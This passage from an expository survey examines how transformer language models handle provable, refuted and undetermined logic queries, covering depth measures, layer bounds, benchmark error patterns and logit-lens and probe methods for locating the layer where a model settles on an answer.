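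Unprovable queries have no such single number. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a depth that suits backward search. For every possible attempt to prove the query, it counts the steps along the branch that fails soonest, then takes the largest count. The only attempt to prove "calm" fails after one step, at "patient", so the backward depth of "calm" is 1.

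Forward chaining takes longer. The first round adds "helpful" and "not short", the second adds "trusted", and the third adds "busy". The exhaustion depth is 3, and a program needs a fourth pass to discover that nothing new appears. Adding rules to the Anna premises can change either measure without affecting the other:

| Added rules | Backward depth of "calm" | Exhaustion depth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 |
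| busy people are tired; tired people are irritable | 1 | 5 |
| gentle people are calm; mild people are gentle; quiet people are mild | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the new rules extend a chain unrelated to calmness. In the third, they create another possible route to "calm", which fails only when the search reaches "quiet". None of those three rules fires, so forward chaining ends at the same point as before.

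The choice of depth measure affects what a comparison between labels can show. Vompa and Tammet found that balancing random unprovable problems by backward depth, as earlier work had done, leaves most of them with a shallow exhaustion depth. A model could then guess the label from the shape of the rule network. They balanced their training data by exhaustion depth instead, with 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and label.

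With that matching, a model that simply chains forward needs the same number of rounds for provable and unprovable queries of depth 3. But within a single puzzle, provable queries can be proved in any round up to exhaustion, so such a model would on average settle them earlier than unprovable ones. The way researchers selected the puzzles could therefore create or remove a gap between the labels.

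### How many layers each method needs

Vompa and Tammet write λ(δ) for the smallest number of layers that can solve problems of depth δ. They propose that λ(δ) = Ω(δ) for forward chaining, so the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to depth. They assume that attention can retrieve information from across the text only once per layer. If one layer derives that Anna is helpful, only a later layer can use that result to derive that she is trusted. They state the bound "hypothetically", as a conjecture about models that chain forward, and it does not rule out a faster method.

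Zhang and colleagues proved the complementary claim that about one layer per step is enough. Their proof uses BERT, an early transformer whose tokens can attend in both directions. With suitable weights, an n-layer BERT can solve every problem in their puzzle format that needs at most n − 2 steps. The first layer arranges the text, and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. The last layer also checks whether the query has appeared. They built this model with BERT's standard 12 layers, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

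The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training will find them. BERT trained on puzzles from one random generator scored 95.5% on that generator's depth-6 puzzles but only 57.3% on depth-6 puzzles from another.

#### The shortcut for single-condition rules

When every rule has one condition, a reasoner can join rules before applying them to a fact. One parallel pass over "kind people are helpful", "helpful people are trusted" and "trusted people are busy" produces "kind people are trusted" and "helpful people are busy". A second pass produces "kind people are busy". A chain of eight rules takes three passes and a chain of sixteen takes four, so the number of passes is about log₂ of the depth.

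*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes this as repeated squaring of a matrix. Let R have a 1 in row i and column j if a rule leads directly from statement i to statement j, or if i and j are the same, and a 0 otherwise. The non-zero entries of R² mark every pair connected by at most two rules, those of R⁴ every pair connected by at most four, and so on. If a chain of rules connects two of N statements, the shortest such chain has at most N − 1 rules. Once the squarings cover that length, a zero shows that no chain connects the pair. The shortcut therefore makes it faster to establish that a conclusion is unprovable, as well as that it is provable.

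For this case, Vompa and Tammet suggest a lower limit of Ω(log δ) layers, which is also a hypothesis. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that logarithmic depth is enough for a simplified transformer, in which attention falls only on the highest-scoring tokens. The proof gives 32 layers for graphs of up to 128 points and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion, which implies two extra layers each time the graph doubles in size. The matching claim that no fixed number of layers works for graphs of every size depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

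#### Why several conditions defeat it

Composing rules for "calm" means replacing both "helpful" and "patient" with the conditions of the rules that lead to them, in every possible combination. If three rules lead to each statement and each rule has two conditions, replacing the conditions once turns the three rules for "calm" into 27 longer ones, each with up to four conditions. A second pass, which combines these longer rules, produces more than 14 million. Most of these are useless, but Vompa and Tammet note that planning which combinations to make is an NP-hard problem. Forward chaining avoids this growth because it keeps only facts, and a puzzle has a limited number of those.

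Complexity theory gives a more general reason to doubt that another shortcut exists. Dantsin and colleagues show that provability is P-complete even with two conditions per rule, so any problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. If a parallel method could solve every two-condition puzzle in a number of rounds bounded by a power of the logarithm of the puzzle's size, it could solve all those other problems similarly fast. Most complexity theorists consider this unlikely, though nobody has proved it impossible. The limit on Horn clauses in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* depends on the conjecture that no such method exists, and the limit also applies when the number of layers grows as a power of the logarithm.

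The problem can be P-complete and still have a linear-time algorithm. The total number of steps grows only linearly with the input, but in the worst case many of them have to happen in sequence.

#### Lower bounds without a conjecture

Some limits on transformers hold without any unproved assumption, but they say little about puzzles of ordinary size. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers two-step lookups, such as finding a person's manager and then that manager's office. It proves that one layer cannot perform every such lookup over n items if

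H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. For a layer with 32 heads, vectors of length 4,096 and 16-bit precision, the left side is about 2.1 million, so the theorem only applies above roughly 124,000 items.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to several layers, using a more complicated task in which each lookup also depends on part of the query. The construction requires enormous inputs. One of its size parameters is K = (HdpL)⁸ · 8^(2L²), where L is the number of layers. Even with two layers and HdpL = 1,000, K is about 10³¹.

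According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it remains open whether such a bound holds for plain chains of lookups, which are closer to Anna's puzzle. The paper proves a bound only for models that are restricted in where they can attend. For models without those restrictions, its argument that longer chains generally require more layers relies on a complexity conjecture.

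Backward search also requires remembering which points have already been visited. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies how a transformer can choose the next point in a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. For a graph of N points, a single layer needs a capacity (heads × vector length × precision) that grows at least as fast as N². With two layers, a capacity proportional to N log N per layer is enough. Unlike the multi-step bounds, this result shows how much a second layer reduces the capacity needed per layer, and it doesn't imply that each step of a search requires its own layer.

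### What each strategy predicts

If a model carries out one step per layer, not counting the layers it uses to read the text and produce a word, then three simple strategies lead to answers at different layers for the two Anna queries.

| Strategy | "Busy" settled after | "Calm" settled after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining with a test for exhaustion | 3 steps | 3 steps, or 4 with a confirming pass |
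| Forward chaining with "unprovable" as the default | 3 steps | 0 steps |
| Backward search | 3 steps | 1 step |

With the test for exhaustion, the model has no basis for calling "calm" unprovable until nothing new appears. The default strategy treats every query as unprovable until a derivation succeeds, as the model that Zhang and colleagues constructed does. It gives the same final answers if there are enough layers, but its intermediate layers look very different. A probe or logit lens might find "unprovable" from the start, long before the model has ruled out a proof. An early reading of "unprovable" for an unprovable query is therefore compatible with either backward search or a default answer. Provable queries help to separate the two, because a default would make "busy" look unprovable in the early layers too.

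Backward search does not always settle unprovable queries early, as the "gentle, mild, quiet" rules show. It can also reach dead ends before finding a proof. In an example from Dantsin and colleagues, a steam engine has to shut down if it overheats or leaks. The signals establish a leak but not overheating, so a program that checks overheating first fails on that branch before it proves, from the leak, that the engine has to shut down. A transformer could follow both branches in the same layer and avoid the delay.

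The direction a model learns may depend on the shape of the puzzle. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* trained a two-layer model to write out paths through a binary tree. The model reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data when it wrote paths from leaf to root, but only 54% after 50 passes when it wrote them from the root to a given leaf. Each point in the tree has two children but only one parent, so the upward path never requires a choice. Because the model wrote out the paths step by step, the experiment does not show which direction a model would use in a direct answer.

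The two sets of rules added to the Anna premises test more directly whether a model chains forward or searches backward. If it chains forward to exhaustion, the "tired" and "irritable" rules should delay its answer about "calm", and the "gentle, mild, quiet" rules should not. If it searches backward, the reverse should hold. Both versions need the same number of rules, because that number is a clue to the label. Zhang and colleagues found that in one of their random datasets, well over half of the queries were provable in puzzles with more than 40 rules. Extra rules can create new proofs but never remove old ones, so we should expect some correlation of this kind in most datasets.

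Premise order provides another test for models whose tokens attend only to earlier ones. If "trusted people are busy" comes before "kind people are helpful", the activations over the first rule cannot yet reflect that Anna is trusted. The model has to complete that part of the forward chain at a later token. A backward search that begins at a final question can use all the premises from the start, so shuffling them should disrupt it less.

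## How reliably models recognise undetermined conclusions

Language models sometimes miss an inference and answer "unknown" when the premises settle the question, and sometimes make an unsupported inference and give a definite answer when the premises leave it open. Which error is more common depends on the model, whether it reasons at length before answering, and the kind of question.

### Finding undetermined items and being right about them

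Three labels and three answers give nine combinations. The numbers below describe an invented model that answers 100 questions of each kind.

| Correct label | Answers "true" | Answers "false" | Answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| provable | 55, correct | 0, reversed | 45, false "unknown" |
| refuted | 2, reversed | 38, correct | 60, false "unknown" |
| undetermined | 3, overcommitted | 2, overcommitted | 95, correct |

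A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would think this model excellent at recognising undetermined conclusions. But it answers "unknown" 200 times, and only 95 of those answers are right. The share of undetermined items that a model finds is its recall for that label, and the share of its "unknown" answers that are right is its precision:

recall = 95 / (3 + 2 + 95) = 95%

precision = 95 / (45 + 60 + 95) = 47.5%

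Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If only 20 of the items were undetermined and the error rates stayed the same, the model would answer "unknown" 124 times and be right 19 times, or 15%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each label can therefore overstate how often "unknown" would be right in settings where few questions are undetermined. Many papers combine recall and precision into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 63% for the original mix.

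### The missing worked examples

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) built a system in which a language model repeatedly selects a few facts and rules and infers one new fact from them. They tested it on ProofWriter's open-world data after removing every undetermined item. Each remaining item came with a proof of the statement or its negation, which could serve as a worked example. They saw no clear reasoning trace for undetermined items, because a reasoner would first have to list every derivable fact. Their system also ran for a fixed number of steps, so it could not detect when nothing more could be derived.

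Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, likewise wrote that undetermined items have no natural chain of thought, but they kept the label. Their system searches backwards from the statement and returns "unknown" if every route fails. It also returns "unknown" when it reaches a preset depth limit, so some of these answers may only mean that the search stopped too early.

Kazemi and colleagues ran their backward-search system with Google's PaLM 540B on ProofWriter questions needing up to five steps. With all three labels included, its accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms than that of chain-of-thought prompting and 56% higher than that of Selection-Inference. Without the undetermined items, chain-of-thought prompting was competitive. The 44% was the largest gain over chain-of-thought prompting that they highlighted, but they also report gains of 43% on a reworded version of the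 data and 37% on PrOntoQA, a benchmark with no "unknown" label. The largest gain over Selection-Inference, 113%, was also on PrOntoQA, so backward search evidently helped with more than undetermined items.

The lack of a natural chain may not be the only reason chain-of-thought prompting did worse with three labels. In the data without undetermined items, statements containing "not" were mostly refuted and the others mostly provable. Adding undetermined items, with and without "not", removed much of that clue. Kazemi and colleagues also checked 50 correct chain-of-thought answers from the two-label data and found a valid proof in only 28% of them. Some of the apparent difficulty with "unknown" could therefore come from losing the clue.

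All three methods leaned towards "unknown" on the three-label data, the backward system least. Kazemi and colleagues looked at questions where a proof existed but Selection-Inference answered "unknown". The system's five inferences were all different in only 29% of these cases. In the rest, it repeated at least one inference, and in 7% of cases all five were the same.

It is logically possible to write a worked example for an undetermined item. The example can list every derivable fact, as Vompa and Tammet's traces do, or give a short certificate like the one for "calm". The difficulty in 2022 was that ProofWriter supplied proofs only for settled items. Some researchers still leave out the "unknown" label. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) drops it from ProofWriter and from FLD, another deduction benchmark, because it would mix failures of the paper's method with real undecidability.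 The paper describes the problem fairly, but without the label nobody can measure how often a method answers "unknown" for a settled item or "true" or "false" for an undetermined one.

### Answers by correct label on QMFOL

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, generated 2,880 questions, 960 for each label. Their program starts with a chain of rules, then adds further conditions joined by "and" and further outcomes joined by "or". Together the rules amount to one long rule from the starting conditions to the possible outcomes. In a tiny version, "kind people are helpful" and "people who are helpful and patient are calm or cheerful" combine into "people who are kind and patient are calm or cheerful". The program then varies the facts and the conclusion:

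| Facts | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is patient and not cheerful | If Anna is kind, she is calm | true |
| Anna is patient and not cheerful | Anna is kind and not calm | false |
| Anna is kind and patient | Anna is calm | unknown |
| Anna is patient and calm | Anna is kind | unknown |

In the third row, Anna must be calm or cheerful, but the premises don't determine which. In the fourth, people who aren't kind may be calm too. Because the rules contain "or", they go beyond Horn rules, and a reasoner cannot settle every question by adding one fact at a time.

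The real puzzles have chains of 5 to 20 rules, with 5 to 20 added conditions or outcomes and up to 20 irrelevant rules. A language model rewrites the formulas as English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics. It then translates the English back into logic, and the program keeps the puzzle only if a theorem prover still gives the intended label. The labels follow classical entailment, so a conclusion can be proved by contradiction, unlike in ProofWriter.

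The first three columns of figures below give the percentage accuracy for each correct label. The last column is calculated from the published distribution of answers.

| Model | Provable | Refuted | Undetermined | Refuted items called "unknown" | Precision of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 0.7 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 5.7 | 94 |
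| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 13.0 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 4.5 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 30.0 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 25.4 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 | 27.1 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 45 |

GPT-5.4 with reasoning off behaves similarly to the invented model. It correctly labelled 92% of the undetermined items "unknown", but its "unknown" answers were wrong more often than right, mainly because it also gave that answer to nearly 88% of the refuted items. High reasoning effort reduced this error rate on refuted items to 5.7%, or about 55 out of 960.

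Zheng and colleagues conclude that models handle "true" items better than "false" or "unknown" ones. In their results, six of the eight configurations were least accurate on "false" items. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning were least accurate on "unknown" ones.

Across the eight configurations taken together, errors on undetermined items are roughly balanced between "true" and "false" because opposite leanings largely cancel out. Most configurations are not balanced individually. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly answered "true" on 7.0% of these items and "false" on 0.9%, while DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning answered "true" on 6.0% and "false" on 10.7%.

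Some overcommitted answers come from outside knowledge. In one puzzle, a premise states that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek V3.2 answered "true" because Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are therefore odd. The label is "unknown", because the premises do not define Mersenne numbers and the model should have set aside what it knew about them. Zheng and colleagues count the answer as an error, but the puzzle is also flawed, since their own instructions required the properties in a puzzle to have independent meanings and these two do not.

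### Why refuted items end up as "unknown"

Zheng and colleagues attribute the weakness on refuted items partly to models' tendency to reason forward. When a conclusion is provable, a model can reach it by working from the premises. When the conclusion is refuted, they find that models typically look for contradictions step by step instead of trying to prove the opposite. A model that finds neither a proof nor a contradiction often answers "unknown".

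One example is the question of whether there is an animal that builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning off derived that web-footed animals without stripes cannot build nests, and correctly answered "false". GPT-5.4 with high reasoning answered "unknown", on the grounds that the premises neither established nor ruled out such an animal.

The GPT-5.4 answer only partly fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation. The model raised the possibility that the conclusion was false, but it seems to have looked for a premise stating the opposite without trying to derive the opposite from the premises. Zheng and colleagues based their explanation on reading responses, and the reasoning a model writes may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

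The benchmark's construction suggests another explanation. Provable conclusions often take the form "if Anna is kind, she is calm", while refuted ones assert a combination, such as "Anna is kind and not calm", or the existence of something with a list of properties. Provable and refuted conclusions therefore differ in form as well as logical status, and one form may be harder for models. Replacing each refuted conclusion with its exact negation would help to separate the two explanations. If a model proved the negation but answered "unknown" to the original, that would show it could carry out the derivation but had not applied it to the original.

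### Checking a statement against its negation

Huang and colleagues put both questions to the model, using FOLIO. They attribute false "unknown" answers to uncertainty, instability or caution in the model, and call them "epistemic" to separate them from genuine ones. Their procedure for reducing them builds on the requirement that the labels of H and not-H mirror each other:

1. Ask the model to label H and not-H. If both labels are definite and mirror each other, accept them.
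2. If either label is "unknown", ask about that side again. The new prompt reserves "unknown" for cases where a specific fact is missing and asks the model to name it.
3. If one side is now definite and the other still "unknown", infer the second from the first.
4. If both remain "unknown", ask two yes-or-no questions, whether the premises entail H and whether they entail not-H. One "yes" and one "no" settle the label. Any other pair leaves it as "unknown".
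5. If both labels are definite but contradict each other, ask the model to choose between them.

In one item, the statement is that the Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico, and the correct label is "false". GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to the statement but "true" to its negation, so the procedure returned "false". The single-call baseline labelled the statement "true", which suggests the model's answer was unstable even at temperature 0.

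The table gives percentages for the 204 test items, of which 69 are undetermined. Precision is calculated from the published counts and rates.

| | GPT-5.2, one call | GPT-5.2, full procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7 | 68.1 | 42.2 | 49.0 |
| Settled items called "unknown" | 41.5 | 36.3 | 72.6 | 53.3 |
| Undetermined items found | 88.4 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 69.6 |
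| Precision of "unknown" | 52 | 55 | 36 | 40 |

The procedure improved both models, but almost half of GPT-5.2's "unknown" answers and three in five of Claude's were still wrong. Two mistaken "unknown" answers still pass the negation check.

Claude also overcommitted on more undetermined items than before (21, up from 13). The third step makes overcommitment more likely because a definite answer to one question overrides an "unknown" on the other. If a model kept a correct "unknown" 81% of the time for each question, independently, it would keep both only 66% of the time. GPT-5.2 showed no such increase, so the effect varies between models.

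It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the logic of negation. The procedure averaged between four and five calls per item, and some of the extra prompts discourage the answer "unknown". Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question several times and taking the most common answer. They tried a simpler version with three calls, which left GPT-5.2's accuracy unchanged on 500 training items and made it answer "unknown" slightly more often, so extra calls alone are not enough. The models also received logical formulas instead of English and did not write out their reasoning, which limits what the results imply for reasoning models that work from text.

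### Asking separately for verification and refutation

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, extend a method that they first published in 2025. One prompt asks a model whether it can verify a claim, and another asks whether it can refute it. Applied to a logic puzzle with consistent premises, the four possible results would mean the following:

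| Can verify | Can refute | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | provable |
| no | yes | refuted |
| no | no | undetermined, or the model missed a proof |
| yes | yes | the model has made a mistake |

A single "unknown" can stand for either of the states in the last two rows. In the fourth step of Huang and colleagues' procedure, two "yes" answers and two "no" answers both lead to "unknown", even though two "yes" answers mean that something has gone wrong.

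Allen and colleagues tested factual knowledge rather than deduction. They took 400 pairs of questions and proposed answers from each of two benchmarks, GPQA, which covers advanced science, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. On both benchmarks, the larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) both verified and refuted the same claim in about 30% of cases, and did neither in about 11%.

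Compared with asking a single true-or-false question, the new method raised these models' F1 score, averaged over the two labels, from 0.633 to 0.699 on GPQA and from 0.657 to 0.736 on SimpleQA. The comparison is biased towards the new method because its score excludes the claims it left undecided, about two-fifths of the total, whereas the single-question score includes every claim. The new method also took more than twice as long.

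Model families differed sharply, in a way that a three-way label would hide. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of claims and did neither for almost none. The Claude models did both for about 20% and neither for about 30%.

Every proposed answer in these tests was either right or wrong, so a result of "neither" meant the model lacked knowledge. The experiments do not test whether separate prompts help a model recognise that a set of premises leaves a question open.

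### Which way the errors lean

*Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) classifies models' errors on four benchmarks, including FOLIO and ProofWriter. In 64.4% of the errors, the model answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "true" or "false". In 24.5%, it answered "true" or "false" when the correct answer was "unknown", and in 11.2% it confused "true" with "false". The paper concludes that models fail mainly through insufficient reasoning.

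These figures are shares of all errors, though, and a three-label benchmark usually has more settled items than undetermined ones. If the labels were equally common, settled items would outnumber undetermined ones two to one, and the error rates per item would differ by a factor of only 1.3. On ProofWriter, 59.3% of the errors were false "unknown" answers and 40.7% were definite answers to undetermined items. The same adjustment would reverse the order, making an undetermined item about 1.4 times as likely to get a definite answer as a settled item is to get "unknown".

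The paper also reports that provable items labelled "unknown" made up 36.0% of errors, compared with 28.4% for refuted items. The difference may arise because its benchmarks contain more provable items, but the result does not support the idea that the items mislabelled "unknown" are always refuted ones.

Rates per item allow a fairer comparison between models. The rates below, rounded to whole percentages, come from the counts and distributions reported by Huang and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues.

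| Model | Task | Settled items called "unknown" | Undetermined items given a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, label only | FOLIO | 41 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, label only | FOLIO | 73 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | QMFOL | 55 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | QMFOL | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | QMFOL | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | QMFOL | 3 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | QMFOL | 16 | 25 |
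| Qwen3-32B | QMFOL | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | QMFOL | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | QMFOL | under 1 | 2 |

Three of the four configurations without extended reasoning leaned heavily towards "unknown". Of the six with extended reasoning, only GPT-5.4 did, and its errors were rare. Two models answered the same questions in both modes, which gives the cleanest comparison. In both models, extended reasoning removed most of the false "unknown" answers. It also made overcommitment rare in GPT-5.4, but reduced it only from 23% to 17% in DeepSeek V3.2. Longer reasoning seems to help models find missed proofs more than it helps them reject bad ones, although this is based on only two models.

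The task and its notation can also affect how often models answer "unknown". On ClosureBench, the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium leaned towards "unknown" because they failed to apply a list of complete predicates. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026) fine-tuned language models on a version of FOLIO and found that English combined with CLIF, a compact logical notation, gave the best results on undetermined items for both small and large models. The paper suggests that the compact notation helps models reason under uncertainty. But it also describes models given CLIF as more conservative overall, and a model that answers "unknown" more often will identify more undetermined items even if its reasoning has not improved.

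## What it means for a model to have settled on an answer at a given layer

To find out whether a model reaches "unknown" at a later layer than "true", a researcher needs a method for reading an answer from each layer and a rule for turning those readings into a single layer number, because accuracy figures don't contain this information. The method and the rule both affect the result.

### The commitment layer

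Let ŷ(l) be the answer that a readout gives after layer l, and let L be the last layer. The commitment layer is

c = min{ l : ŷ(k) = ŷ(L) for every k ≥ l }.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) uses this formula, under the name "stabilization depth", for models that make predictions from tables of data. Suppose the readings for "Anna is calm" are "true" at layers 1 to 3, "unknown" at 4 and 5, "true" at 6, and "unknown" from layer 7 on. The commitment layer is 7, even though "unknown" first appeared at layer 4. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a wrong "unknown" has a commitment layer too. The commitment layer can be identified only after all the later layers have been read, since the answer could still reverse at layer 8.

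The layer at which a model counts as having settled on an answer depends on the rule used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model continuing the sequence A B C A B. The logit lens may show C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6 but in first place only at the final layer. A rule based on the top 20 would then identify a layer six layers earlier than a rule based on first place.

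In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the lens to multiple-choice questions, ranked the option letters at every layer, and found the layer where the average rank of the model's final answer improved most. This layer of fastest change was layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Across four models and four datasets, it differed from the model's usual layer in only two of the 16 combinations. On one dataset, the final answer's average rank at that layer was 1.04 in Qwen, so it already ranked first on almost every question. In Llama, the average was 1.42 on the same questions and 1.97 on another set, so a different option still ranked first on many questions. The layer of fastest change is therefore not always a commitment layer, and an average over all questions can hide a difference between labels.

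### Four readouts

| Readout | What it gives at layer l | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the answer word that the model's output head scores highest | a distinction that does not yet affect the word scores |
| Trained probe | the output of a classifier fitted at that layer | whether the model uses the distinction |
| Aligned readout | the output head's choice after a rotation of the activations | a distinction that no rotation lines up with the output words |
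| Intervention | whether swapping an activation changes the final answer | information with copies in several places |

Vompa and Tammet note that a probe fitted at one layer often fails at the next because each layer transforms the activations. Researchers therefore usually fit a new probe at every layer. Even at the last layer, a probe's prediction may differ from the model's answer, and for those items the formula gives the commitment layer of the probe's prediction rather than of the model's answer.

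In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to name the next closing bracket in a string. A probe recovered the number of open brackets from the model's activations with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right. This gap is less striking because they took the activations at the end of written steps that already stated the number, so the probe may simply have detected it in the text. Knowing how many brackets are open also doesn't tell you which kind to close next.

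Vompa and Tammet's aligned readout uses the model's own output head at each layer instead of fitting a new classifier. They collect activations H(l) from a sample of training puzzles and find the rotation or reflection R that brings H(l)R as close as possible to the final layer's activations. They then apply the output head to H(l)R and compare the scores for "provable" and "unprovable". The method assumes that a weighted sum of the activations can recover provability and that logical information is arranged consistently across layers.

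This readout is described as training-free and uses no labels, but it is fitted to the final layer, where the answer is already present. If an early layer contains only a surface cue that correlates with the answer, the best-fitting rotation may turn that cue towards the answer's direction. The readout would then detect provability before the model had worked it out. The plain logit lens avoids this risk because it fits nothing to the data.

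Suppose that in the patching test on the Anna puzzle, swapping the last token's activation changes the answer to match the swapped-in activation at layer 9 and later, but not at earlier layers. Then that token carries the relevant difference by layer 9. After a swap at an earlier layer, the model can still retrieve the difference from other tokens. If two tokens carry copies of the difference, swapping only one may not change the answer.

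The order in which these methods detect an answer varies between studies. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on prompts that called for one of three emotions. Steering, which changes the activations to push the output towards a target, worked best at layer 19. A probe reached 95% of its peak at layer 20, and the emotion word first entered the lens's top 50 candidates at layer 23. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), by contrast, the lens gave the earliest reading. Across 30 items with two possible answers, it showed a preference at a median layer of 4.5, while the paper's own measure of internal commitment did so at layer 11. Part of the disagreement arises because the methods use different criteria, such as a peak, 95% of a peak or entry into the top 50.

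### The default-answer problem

In this invented example, a 12-layer model labels queries "provable" or "unprovable", and a readout scores each query at every layer. A positive score means "provable" and a negative one means "unprovable". Every query starts with a negative score, and the scores in each group are spread evenly over the ranges shown.

| Layer | Scores of provable items | Scores of unprovable items | Provable items right | Unprovable items right | AUROC |
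|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.0 to −2.0 | −3.0 to −2.0 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2.8 to −1.8 | −3.0 to −2.0 | 0% | 100% | 0.68 |
| 4 | −2.5 to −1.5 | −3.0 to −2.0 | 0% | 100% | 0.88 |
| 5 | −2.0 to −1.0 | −3.0 to −2.0 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −3.0 to −2.0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

If no score changes sign after layer 6, the commitment layer is 1 for every unprovable item and 6 for every provable one. At layer 2, though, the two groups have identical scores, which the model could produce without processing the premises. It is right about the unprovable items at that layer only because its default answer matches their label, so the five-layer gap doesn't show that the model works out unprovability earlier.

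The last column removes the illusion. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random provable item scores above a random unprovable one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC(l) = P(score of a provable item > score of an unprovable item).

A value of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the groups, and 1 means that every provable item scores higher than every unprovable one. Adding the same constant to all the scores does not change the value, so a default has no effect on it. In the example, the groups begin to separate at layer 3 and are fully separate at layer 5, one layer before any provable item gets a positive score.

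But AUROC gives only one number per layer, which measures how often provable items score above unprovable ones. Both labels therefore share a single onset, the layer where the separation first becomes clear. Moving the threshold to the median score doesn't produce separate onsets either. With equal numbers of each label, half of all items are provable and half lie above the median, so as many provable items fall below it as unprovable items fall above it, and the two labels always have equal accuracy. In the example, both accuracies are 60% at layer 3, 75% at layer 4 and 100% at layer 5.

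#### A model that always answered yes

A model can favor one answer so strongly that it never gives the other. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and it answered "yes" every time. That difference still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe at layer 18 reached 0.964. Moving the threshold from zero to the median difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

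The default here favours "valid", unlike the default in the invented example, and it depends on the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples, the average moved almost exactly to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC barely changed. Their probe results by layer show a single onset for both labels. AUROC was no higher than 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. Most of the invalid conclusions were refuted, because 527 of the 600 edits reversed a valid conclusion's polarity. The result therefore provides little evidence about undetermined statements.

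#### Which label comes first

In a two-label task, which label a model settles first depends on the choice of threshold. Villuri and colleagues tried to set the threshold for the final answer with a neutral prompt, using placeholder text instead of real content, but accuracy reached only 55.9%. Their estimate of the threshold also shifted by two standard deviations from one placeholder to another.

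Evidence of separate mechanisms would let researchers answer the question without relying on a threshold. Suppose a model has a success signal, which appears when a derivation reaches the query, and an exhaustion signal, which appears when the rules yield nothing new. Deleting the success signal should make the model call provable items "unprovable" without changing its answers on unprovable items. Deleting the exhaustion signal should disrupt only its answers on unprovable items. If both predictions held, researchers could compare the layers at which the two signals first appear. If researchers could find only a success signal, "unprovable" might just be the answer the model gives when that signal is absent.

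### What a third label adds

With the labels provable, refuted and undetermined, there are three pairs to compare, each with its own AUROC curve. Two invented models show how the onsets could differ:

| What the model computes | Provable vs undetermined | Refuted vs undetermined | Provable vs refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a proof of the statement at layer 6, a proof of its negation at layer 9, and otherwise "unknown" | 6 | 9 | 6 |
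| whether the premises settle the question at layer 6, and which way at layer 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The model in the bottom row separates undetermined items from settled ones at an earlier layer than it separates true from false. An experiment with only two labels could not reveal this order. The onset layers show the order in which distinctions appear, but they can't show whether the model identifies undetermined items before settled ones, because the two groups become distinguishable from each other at the same layer.

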